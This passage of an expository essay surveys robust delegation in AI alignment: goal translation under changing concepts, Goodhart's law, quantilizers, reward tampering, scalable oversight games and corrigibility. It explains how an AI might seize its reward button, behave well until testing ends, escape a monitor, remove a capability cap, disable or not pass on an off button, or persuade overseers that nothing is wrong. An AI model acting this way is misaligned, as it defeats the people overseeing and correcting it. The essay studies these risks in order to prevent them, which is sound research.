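Such an agent will also change its model many times. If it translates its goal from each model to the next, the goal may blur a little at every step. In the corridor, translating the second square into the new model and back returns the second square 85% of the time. After ten round trips, it returns the second square 47% of the time and the third 43% of the time. The agent could avoid this by keeping its original model and always translating from that. But de Blanc's criterion relies on the two models having nearly the same structure, which becomes less likely as the agent learns more.

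### Concepts that any good model has to contain

Some concepts carry over much more reliably than the third square. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions for this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, each of which accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, exactly when someone could work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

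The temperature of a gas meets these conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, the details of one part don't help you predict the other. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so it must determine anything they have in common, including the temperature. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the full description of either part as his variable, and he can work out a concept in both cases only if each part alone determines it.

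So the agent that learned quantum mechanics may be able to keep its goal. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Its main limitation for delegation is that it assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions, while a more capable successor usually predicts better. However, they have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it.

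A goal usually involves many concepts that depend on each other. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of such concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

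In a small example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), one coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses choose three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If each word has its own notebook, each notebook holds two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of word. When a guest asks about the first two words, the clerk fetches four bits, although the answer contains only three, because both notebooks include the topic. If the topic has its own notebook, the clerk fetches only three bits. But if that notebook's tags omit the first word, the first word's own notebook has to repeat the topic, and the clerk fetches four bits again.

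Eisenstat proved that any two systems of notebooks that come close enough to the lowest possible cost contain approximately the same concepts. So an agent and its later self should be able to translate between their concepts if both organize the answers to the same questions well. The theory also allows new concepts that can't be defined in terms of the old ones, which an account of long-term learning needs. Since 2025, Demski has hoped that this work will soon let researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction) in mathematics that still applies when the ontology changes. That would fill a gap in his theorems about trust, which currently rely on one fixed set of concepts.

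For now it is mostly a hope. Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and relevance* that the two agents must already share the questions, though they needn't agree on the answers. Some data have no near-perfect condensation, and the theory ignores how much computation the clerk needs. Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good system. He tried the scoring rule on features from small language models and got sensible results, but he didn't test whether two systems with good scores agree.

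In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), the hidden concepts in one example are the biases of many dice, and each observation might be the sum of two rolls. Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and is looking for more realistic ones. He also describes a random walk, where two good models can divide the same path at different points. A single variable in one model then corresponds to a small group of variables in the other. An agent whose goal mentioned only that single variable would have to work out how the goal applies to the group.

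Confused goals would remain a problem even with a complete theory of how to translate goals into new concepts. For example, a child may want the moon to stop following the car, but no good model of the world contains a moon that follows cars.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Now suppose the successor keeps the same concepts and only gets better at finding high scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who wants states of the world with a high true value *G* but can see only a measure *M*. This person accepts a state only if *M* is at least *c*. Raising *c* means optimizing harder, and the paper distinguishes four ways this can break the link between *M* and *G*.

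In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the true value plus random error, so an option chosen for its high score tends to have a large error too. Suppose the true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width around zero. An option with a score of 4 is worth only 2 on average. An agent can correct for this with a Bayes estimate, which here means halving every score. Its estimates will then be right on average, but it will pick the same option as before.

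Sometimes the correction also improves the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value follows a bell curve with variance 1 (take the mean to be 0), and the measure is the true value plus or minus 10, with equal odds. An option that scores 11.2 is worth either 1.2 or 21.2, and 21.2 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an option that scores −8.1 is worth 1.9 rather than −18.1, so it is the better option despite its far lower score. With ten options, five of which have the +10, choosing the highest score gets the best of those five, worth 1.16 on average. Choosing the highest Bayes estimate gets the best of all ten, worth 1.54 on average, because the estimate removes almost all the noise.

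This works because the agent knows what the errors look like. Demski and Garrabrant caution that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the agent's prior allows for what is really going on. Rare, very large errors are the most dangerous to overlook. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether too much optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common extreme errors are.

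For example, suppose true values follow the same bell curve and the measure is exactly right 999 times in 1,000. Otherwise it is off by a random amount between −100 and 100. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten options is misled about once in 200 choices and gets an average true value of about 1.5. A stronger agent that uses the same measure to pick from 10,000 options is misled 99% of the time, because a few of the options will have enormous errors in their favour, and it gets an average of less than 0.1. A builder who watched the weaker agent make 50 choices would have a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

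Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to situations unlike those in which the measure worked. Suppose *s* litres of water produce *s* − *s*²/100 kilos of tomatoes. Someone who has never used more than 5 litres might conclude that each litre produces a kilo, and within that range they would be off by at most a quarter of a kilo. An optimizer that relied on this rule might use 100 litres, expecting 100 kilos, and get none. A Bayesian agent could in principle allow for such surprises. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior could account for the flaws in proposals that a powerful search has selected because they score well under that prior.

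In causal Goodhart, raising the measure breaks its link with the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything, and a builder who puts up so many windmills that they change the wind. To avoid these mistakes, an agent has to predict correctly what would happen if it acted differently. This is hard for embedded agents even when they are only choosing between two banknotes.

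Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras. The problem also matters to an agent that only wants to trust its future self. If it searches a large enough space of programs or plans, it will come across some that act against it, and it is likely to select those that score well for bad reasons.

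Demski and Garrabrant say these problems tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer no proof, and there are exceptions, since even a very weak agent can carry an umbrella to try to make it rain. The exact order matters less than the fact that some failures hardly ever occur below a certain level. Using 5 litres of water, for example, won't show anyone what 100 litres do. An adversary even has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. Good results with a weak successor are therefore poor evidence about a strong one, however many tests the builder runs.

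### Limiting how hard the successor optimizes

If hard optimization causes the trouble, a builder could limit it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. The agent starts with a distribution of actions that the builder trusts, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by the measure and picks one at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction *f*. Ranking by the measure leads the agent to good and sometimes novel actions, while the trusted distribution makes bizarre ones unlikely.

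Suppose the measure overestimates actions from the trusted distribution by *c* on average, counting an underestimate as zero. If the average overestimate in the top fraction is *e*, that fraction alone contributes *f* × *e* to the overall average. So *f* × *e* can't be more than *c*, which gives

$$e \le \frac{c}{f}.$$

The worst case is that every overestimated action is in the top fraction. The builder doesn't need to know which actions those are. Here is the bound for an average error of 0.001:

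| Actions the quantilizer chooses from | Greatest expected overestimate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.001 |
| The top 1% | 0.1 |
| The top thousandth | 1 |
| The top millionth | 1,000 |

If true values lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.1 is useful, but a bound of 1 or more, such as 1,000, rules nothing out. To get back to 0.1 with the top millionth, the builder would need a trusted distribution with an average error of one ten-millionth.

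Choosing from the top 1% is roughly like taking the best of a hundred human attempts, which is an improvement on one attempt. But people want a much smarter successor for the plans that humans would rarely think of. If a human would come up with such a plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that reliably chose plans of that quality would have a bound of a million. The formula gives a bound for every *f*, but above a certain level of optimization that bound is too high to guarantee anything. Demski and Garrabrant add that a builder who gradually lowers *f* will seem to get better and better results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

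The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% can make any action up to 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and a human would make each of them 1% of the time. The chance that the human makes all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. If those moves are the top 1% at every step, the quantilizer is certain to make all ten. The builder could have it choose one complete plan at the start, so that the factor of 100 applies only once. But then the early self has to pick every later response, including those for situations that only the later self will understand.

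A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build another quantilizer. Its rule restricts which action it takes, but it judges how a successor will choose only by the measure. A maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring action, usually scores better. Suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely successor designs, 990 quantilizers and 10 maximizers, and the maximizers have the highest expected scores. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% is then certain to build a maximizer.

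MIRI's summary notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if its trusted distribution treats handing over to a maximizer as bizarre. That protection weakens over many decisions. If the distribution gives such a handover a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% could choose it with a probability of up to one in 10,000. If the risk is that high each time, there is a 63% chance that it will have handed over to a maximizer after 10,000 independent decisions. It is also unclear where a later quantilizer would get its trusted distribution, because "what a typical human would do" has no clear meaning for a choice between technologies that no human understands.

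### Pointing to what someone values

None of these problems would arise if the successor optimized the goal itself, but the initial agent may be unable to write its goal down. The initial agent could try to use the successor's intelligence to work out the goal. For example, the programmers could press a reward button whenever the successor does something they like, and let it infer what they want.

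But a capable successor can get even more reward by taking control of the button, which is called wireheading. It might behave well until it has the chance. The programmers could replace the button with a box inside the agent that decides on rewards and punishes any attempt to tamper with it, but an agent that understands its situation still has a motive to defeat the box.

The problem disappears if the agent uses the box to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans. Suppose a greenhouse robot can tend the plants, for a reward of 10, or tape down the button and let the plants die, for a reward of 1,000. A robot that maximizes reward tapes down the button. If the robot instead predicts each plan's outcome and evaluates it with its present box, dead plants get a low value whatever the button would register, so the robot tends the plants. Demski and Garrabrant credit Daniel Dewey with proposing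 this design in 2011 and call it an observation-utility agent. A reward-maximizing agent works against one safeguard after another, and they were struck that this change removes its motive to do so.

The drawback of this change is that if the robot's concepts change, the box may no longer be able to evaluate predicted outcomes, because it has to recognize plants in the terms the robot uses for its predictions. A goal defined by button presses or thermometer readings avoids this problem because it keeps its meaning whatever the robot learns.

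Someone also has to supply the box's values. An observation-utility agent can learn them by starting with a prior over possible utility functions and treating human behavior as evidence. This requires a way to identify humans, and a system that was merely good at recognizing them might be satisfied by something that only looked like an approving human. Even if the agent finds the right people, it might change what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug, which would be much easier to supply than what they wanted before.

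The pattern they see here is that the agent has a motive to tamper with whatever its designers mark as the source of value. They want a stable pointer to value, which would let the successor refer to someone's values without gaining a reason to alter them, but nobody has a general solution.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so a room with a broken sensor can report its own value as 100 with no other feedback to correct it. A partial remedy is to let feedback about a state come from other states, as Tom Everitt and colleagues do in a 2017 paper that Demski and Garrabrant cite. If observers in four other rooms rate that room at 2 or 3, the agent has a chance of learning its real value. This protects against some corrupt feedback, but a successor powerful enough to influence every room could still corrupt all of it.

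The initial agent is the natural source of feedback about its own goals, but it may know too little to judge what the successor proposes. Another approach is to make the initial agent more capable while keeping its values. In a 2018 proposal by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, many simulated copies of the agent divide a hard question into parts. If each copy passes on ten smaller questions, six rounds produce a million questions at the lowest level. But the initial agent must already be good at breaking problems down, and some problems may not divide into parts it can understand.

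An agent that has been learning for thirty years could consult a working copy of its original self about the goal they shared. But it would have to translate its questions into the copy's old concepts, so the answers would be only as reliable as the translation.

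## Deciding whether a theory with a limited range is enough

Someone who builds successors could reasonably ask for a theory that gives a real guarantee only up to a stated level of capability. Such a theory would surely be easier to find than one that covers every level. Engineers have no theory for building bridges that can carry unlimited weight, but they can work out a bridge's maximum load, leave a margin and post the limit.

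Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They call an approach robust to scale if it still works, or fails gracefully, as capability changes. An approach without this robustness may still be usable, they say, but its builder needs a strong reason to think the system is at the right scale.

Goodhart's law causes trouble when a system is too strong for its design, but a system can also be too weak for its design. Garrabrant's example in *Robustness to Scale* is a system that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors can multiply until it pursues an almost random goal. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the AI alignment company Conjecture, describes coming to appreciate this danger only late. The danger matters even for a theory that covers unlimited successors, because a guarantee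 for perfectly rational agents may not hold for nearly rational ones.

Garrabrant also warns against designs that depend on evenly matched parts. If one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws, a much stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. This risk is especially important for the most popular way of avoiding a theory with unlimited range.

### Growing in small steps

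Perhaps nobody has to trust an arbitrarily capable successor. Each agent could align one slightly more capable than itself, and that agent could align the next.

Iterated amplification, a proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei to divide a hard question among many copies of an agent, grows in this way. Suppose an assistant can check one page of a book for mistakes. In the amplification step, a person checks a ten-page chapter by giving ten copies of the assistant a page each and comparing their reports. In the distillation step, the person trains a new assistant to produce the same results on its own. Ten copies of the new assistant can check 100 pages, and after another round the team can check 1,000, but the person never reads more than ten reports at a time.

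Each round has to preserve the goal as well as the skill. A contradiction between page 3 and page 870 might not appear in any single report, so the person has to ask for the right information. Demski and Garrabrant add that the person must divide problems up without starting harmful computations. With so many copies available, the person might be tempted to search through millions of possible answers for one that looks good, which brings back Goodhart's law.

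A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* says that their own scheme probably needs to assume only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another commenter replies that this may not be enough if the model plays both sides of an unequal game, such as hiding flaws and finding them, because training could improve one side faster.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the two sides improve. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

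- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor.

They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win 10 games out of 11. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then used the fitted trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final model was 400 points above the first overseer. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in Debate. The estimates generally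 fall further as the gap widens.

These were simple games, and the models were only following instructions to deceive. The exact percentages probably matter less than the way the chain works. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of *A* rating points over an opponent of equal general ability. If each step goes up by *s* points, the chance that one step succeeds is

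$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s-A)/400}}.$$

Let *A* be 800, and let the final model also be 800 points above the first overseer.

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 35% |

Smaller steps help at first because each one is easier. Past some point they hurt, because even an opponent no stronger than the overseer wins about 1% of the time, and more steps mean more chances to lose.

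Suppose the chain continues forever in steps of 160 points, as in the five-step row. If the overseer's advantage stays at 800 points, every step carries the same risk of failure, so the chain is certain to fail eventually. If the advantage grows by 40 points with every step, the endless chain has an 89% chance of success. If it shrinks by 40 points with every step, the seventeenth step has a 50% chance of success.

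Whether a limited theory is enough therefore depends on whether overseers or their opponents improve faster. Engels and colleagues found that overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, but only because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. These results are fairly encouraging, but the paper's model also includes a ceiling, a level of general ability above which a player stops getting better at the game. If overseers reach their ceiling first, their advantage stops growing. Games between existing AI models can't rule this out at levels of ability that no model has reached.

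The supervisor may not need to catch every mistake if the stronger model can perform well despite them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on answers from a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to offer one explanation, which is that a student with a limited number of examples can't copy its teacher exactly, errors included.

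However, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in their model, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. If a supervisor marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, the student can average out the mistakes as it sees more examples. But if the supervisor always marks confident answers as correct, more examples only make the student surer that confident answers are correct, and it may teach the same thing to the next model if it supervises one.

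Small steps do seem better than large ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak models could judge strong ones in some settings but failed when the gap between them was too large. But anyone who plans to repeat a step needs a reason to believe it will keep working. Because that reason has to cover every later step, it would itself be a theory without an upper limit. Agents that rely on proof had this problem, since each could justify the next only by giving it a weaker logic.

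### Stopping at a cap

A builder could avoid endless repetition by letting capability grow only as far as the theory covers. A successor that could cure most diseases would be worth having even if it never improved again.

But the cap has to last, and most goals give the successor a reason to remove it. If the successor expects to score 80 with the cap and 95 without it, minus 1 point for removing it, then removal gains it 14 points. It could also leave its own cap in place and build something more capable, or run a thousand copies of itself. A theory that justified trust in the cap would have to cover all of these cases.

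The builder could instead keep the learning method fixed and let only what the system learns grow. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search for good solutions can produce a mesa-optimizer, a program that does its own searching, and its goal may differ slightly from that of the original search. For example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things.

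Someone also has to know where the theory's range ends, and good behavior so far is poor evidence about that. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple example. A trustworthy program prints 1 forever, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. The builder can't understand the code but limits its length to *L*. Some programs within that limit print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain by observation alone, the builder would have to wait longer than the longest such delay, which grows with *L* faster than any function a computer can calculate.

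Delays of this kind can be very long even in tiny programs. A Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer, can run for up to 47,176,870 steps before stopping if it has two symbols and five internal states. With six states, the maximum has too many digits to write out. Capping program size therefore limits the number of possible programs but does little to limit how long a bad one can look good. These are worst cases, and a builder who could read the code would easily solve the problem. A strong reason to think a system is at the right scale has to come largely from understanding it.

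### How long a bounded theory would last

A cap also needs a unit. For current AI systems, the best-known candidate is the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

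In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a theory of delegation holds for any successor with a horizon up to 100 times today's. Successors outgrow it after

$$3.6 \times \log_2 100 \approx 3.6 \times 6.64 \approx 24 \text{ months}.$$

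The best public models had a horizon of about 27 hours, so the limit would be 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time human work. The table also shows a doubling time of seven months, METR's (2026) figure for the original trend from 2019 to 2025.

| Range of the theory | Lasts, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lasts, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's horizon | 12 months | 23 months |
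| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months | 70 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 72 months | 140 months |

At the current pace, making the theory's range ten times wider gains only one more year.

The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That moves the 24 months by about two months either way. The horizons themselves were less reliable, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. This wouldn't affect the timing of a limit defined as a multiple of today's horizon, but a limit set at a fixed number of hours could be reached about four months earlier or later.

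There is more doubt about whether the trend describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times shorter for work inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter for work inside Google, than estimates based on METR's measure. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of how long the theory would last, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If so, the theory would last longer than two years. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR report attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. If the doubling time halved again, the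 theory would last one year.

The time horizon is only a rough proxy for capability. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work because they have clear instructions and, usually, automatic scoring. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

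Equal multiples in time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Existing theories also state their limits in units other than hours. The countdown through weaker logics allows a certain number of successors, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on what fraction of actions it chooses from. Nobody knows how to convert either limit into a time horizon.

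Measurement also gets harder at the long time horizons where a cap would most depend on it. Earlier in 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A builder whose measurements can be off by a factor of 2.3 should stop at a measured 43 times today's horizon to stay below 100 times.

Two years of justified trust could still be very valuable. The builder could spend them looking for a wider theory, with help from successors that the present theory covers. A bounded theory is therefore a sensible stopgap for someone who can tell when it is about to expire and can stop there. It is much less useful to an agent that keeps learning, because nothing makes the agent stop.

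### Keeping the successor correctable

If the theory will eventually stop applying, the builder might want a successor that people can still correct when that happens. A corrigible successor lets its builders change it or switch it off, and ideally helps them do so. This may be the most attractive way to accept a theory with a limited range, because the builder doesn't have to specify the goal perfectly or foresee every mistake, as long as someone notices mistakes in time to repair them.

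Correction usually conflicts with the goal the successor already has. Suppose a greenhouse robot gets 100 points if it keeps running and 0 if someone presses its off button, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables the button, even after losing 1 point for doing so.

The designers could compensate the robot so that it gets 100 points after a press as well. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100 points and disabling it is still worth 99, so the robot leaves it alone. Then the robot builds a successor. It loses 1 point if it connects the successor to the off button, and the compensation makes up for anything that happens after a press, even if the successor ignores the press. The robot therefore gets 99 points if it connects the button and 100 if it doesn't, so it doesn't connect the button.

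Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied off buttons of this kind in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. They made it a separate requirement that the agent pass the shutdown behavior on to whatever it builds. No proposal they examined met all their requirements.

A more capable successor can be harder to correct even if every successor keeps the button. It is better at influencing the people who decide whether to press the button, and could persuade them that nothing is wrong. Those people also have to recognize a mistake, and the oversight games give little reason to expect that a much weaker overseer will.

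Corrigibility therefore needs a theory that holds as the successor grows, though perhaps a narrower one. The requirement that the successor never resist or manipulate correction may be easier to state at every level of capability than everything the initial agent values. That would be an advantage even if "manipulate" turns out to be nearly as hard to define as the goal.

### Whether there is a theory to find

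A general theory of robust delegation may not exist. Some critics of this research compare momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a short formula, and physicists can prove things about it. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but nobody can give a simple formula for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and where it lives.

The critics call the belief that intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality", and they suspect that intelligence is more like fitness. Human minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copies anyone has made of them. Describing people as having consistent beliefs and goals works well enough in daily life, but it may fail for a vastly more intelligent agent, much as everyday intuitions about falling objects fail in space. There may not be one correct way to "scale up" a person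 who has conflicting moral intuitions.

Defenders reply that a theory can be useful even if intelligence resembles fitness. Biologists don't need a formula for each animal to work out what kinds of evolution are possible. For example, under simple assumptions, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. The calculation is the same for beetles and birch trees. Applying such results to a real forest takes much more research, but biologists would be much worse off without them.

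Some exact results already apply to arbitrarily capable agents. The Löbian obstacle affects agents that rely on proof, however intelligent they are, and the check that a list is sorted works on the output of any sorting program. A theory of trust might need only the conditions under which one agent can rely on another, not a complete theory of minds. These results don't prove that such conditions exist for complex human goals.

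The disagreement, then, is about how much studying the limit of unlimited intelligence can teach us about the systems people will actually build. The evidence so far is mixed, since Löb's theorem applies to modest theorem provers as well as unlimited ones, but the guarantee for perfectly rational agents no longer holds if they are even slightly imperfect. The critics are right that a theory of the limit alone could be useless, but a theory that handles arbitrarily capable successors also has to work at ordinary levels of capability.

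Demski and Garrabrant don't expect anyone to run such a theory as a program. They write that they are "certainly" not imagining future AI systems written in second-order logic, and they don't usually connect each open problem to a particular way for an AI to fail. They compare their work to science and more direct safety research to engineering. They worry that the usual concepts of agency break down for agents that are part of their world, and that developers may build very powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. Löb's theorem, for example, is useful because a builder who knows it won't waste time on designs it rules out, even if the system being built never proves a theorem.
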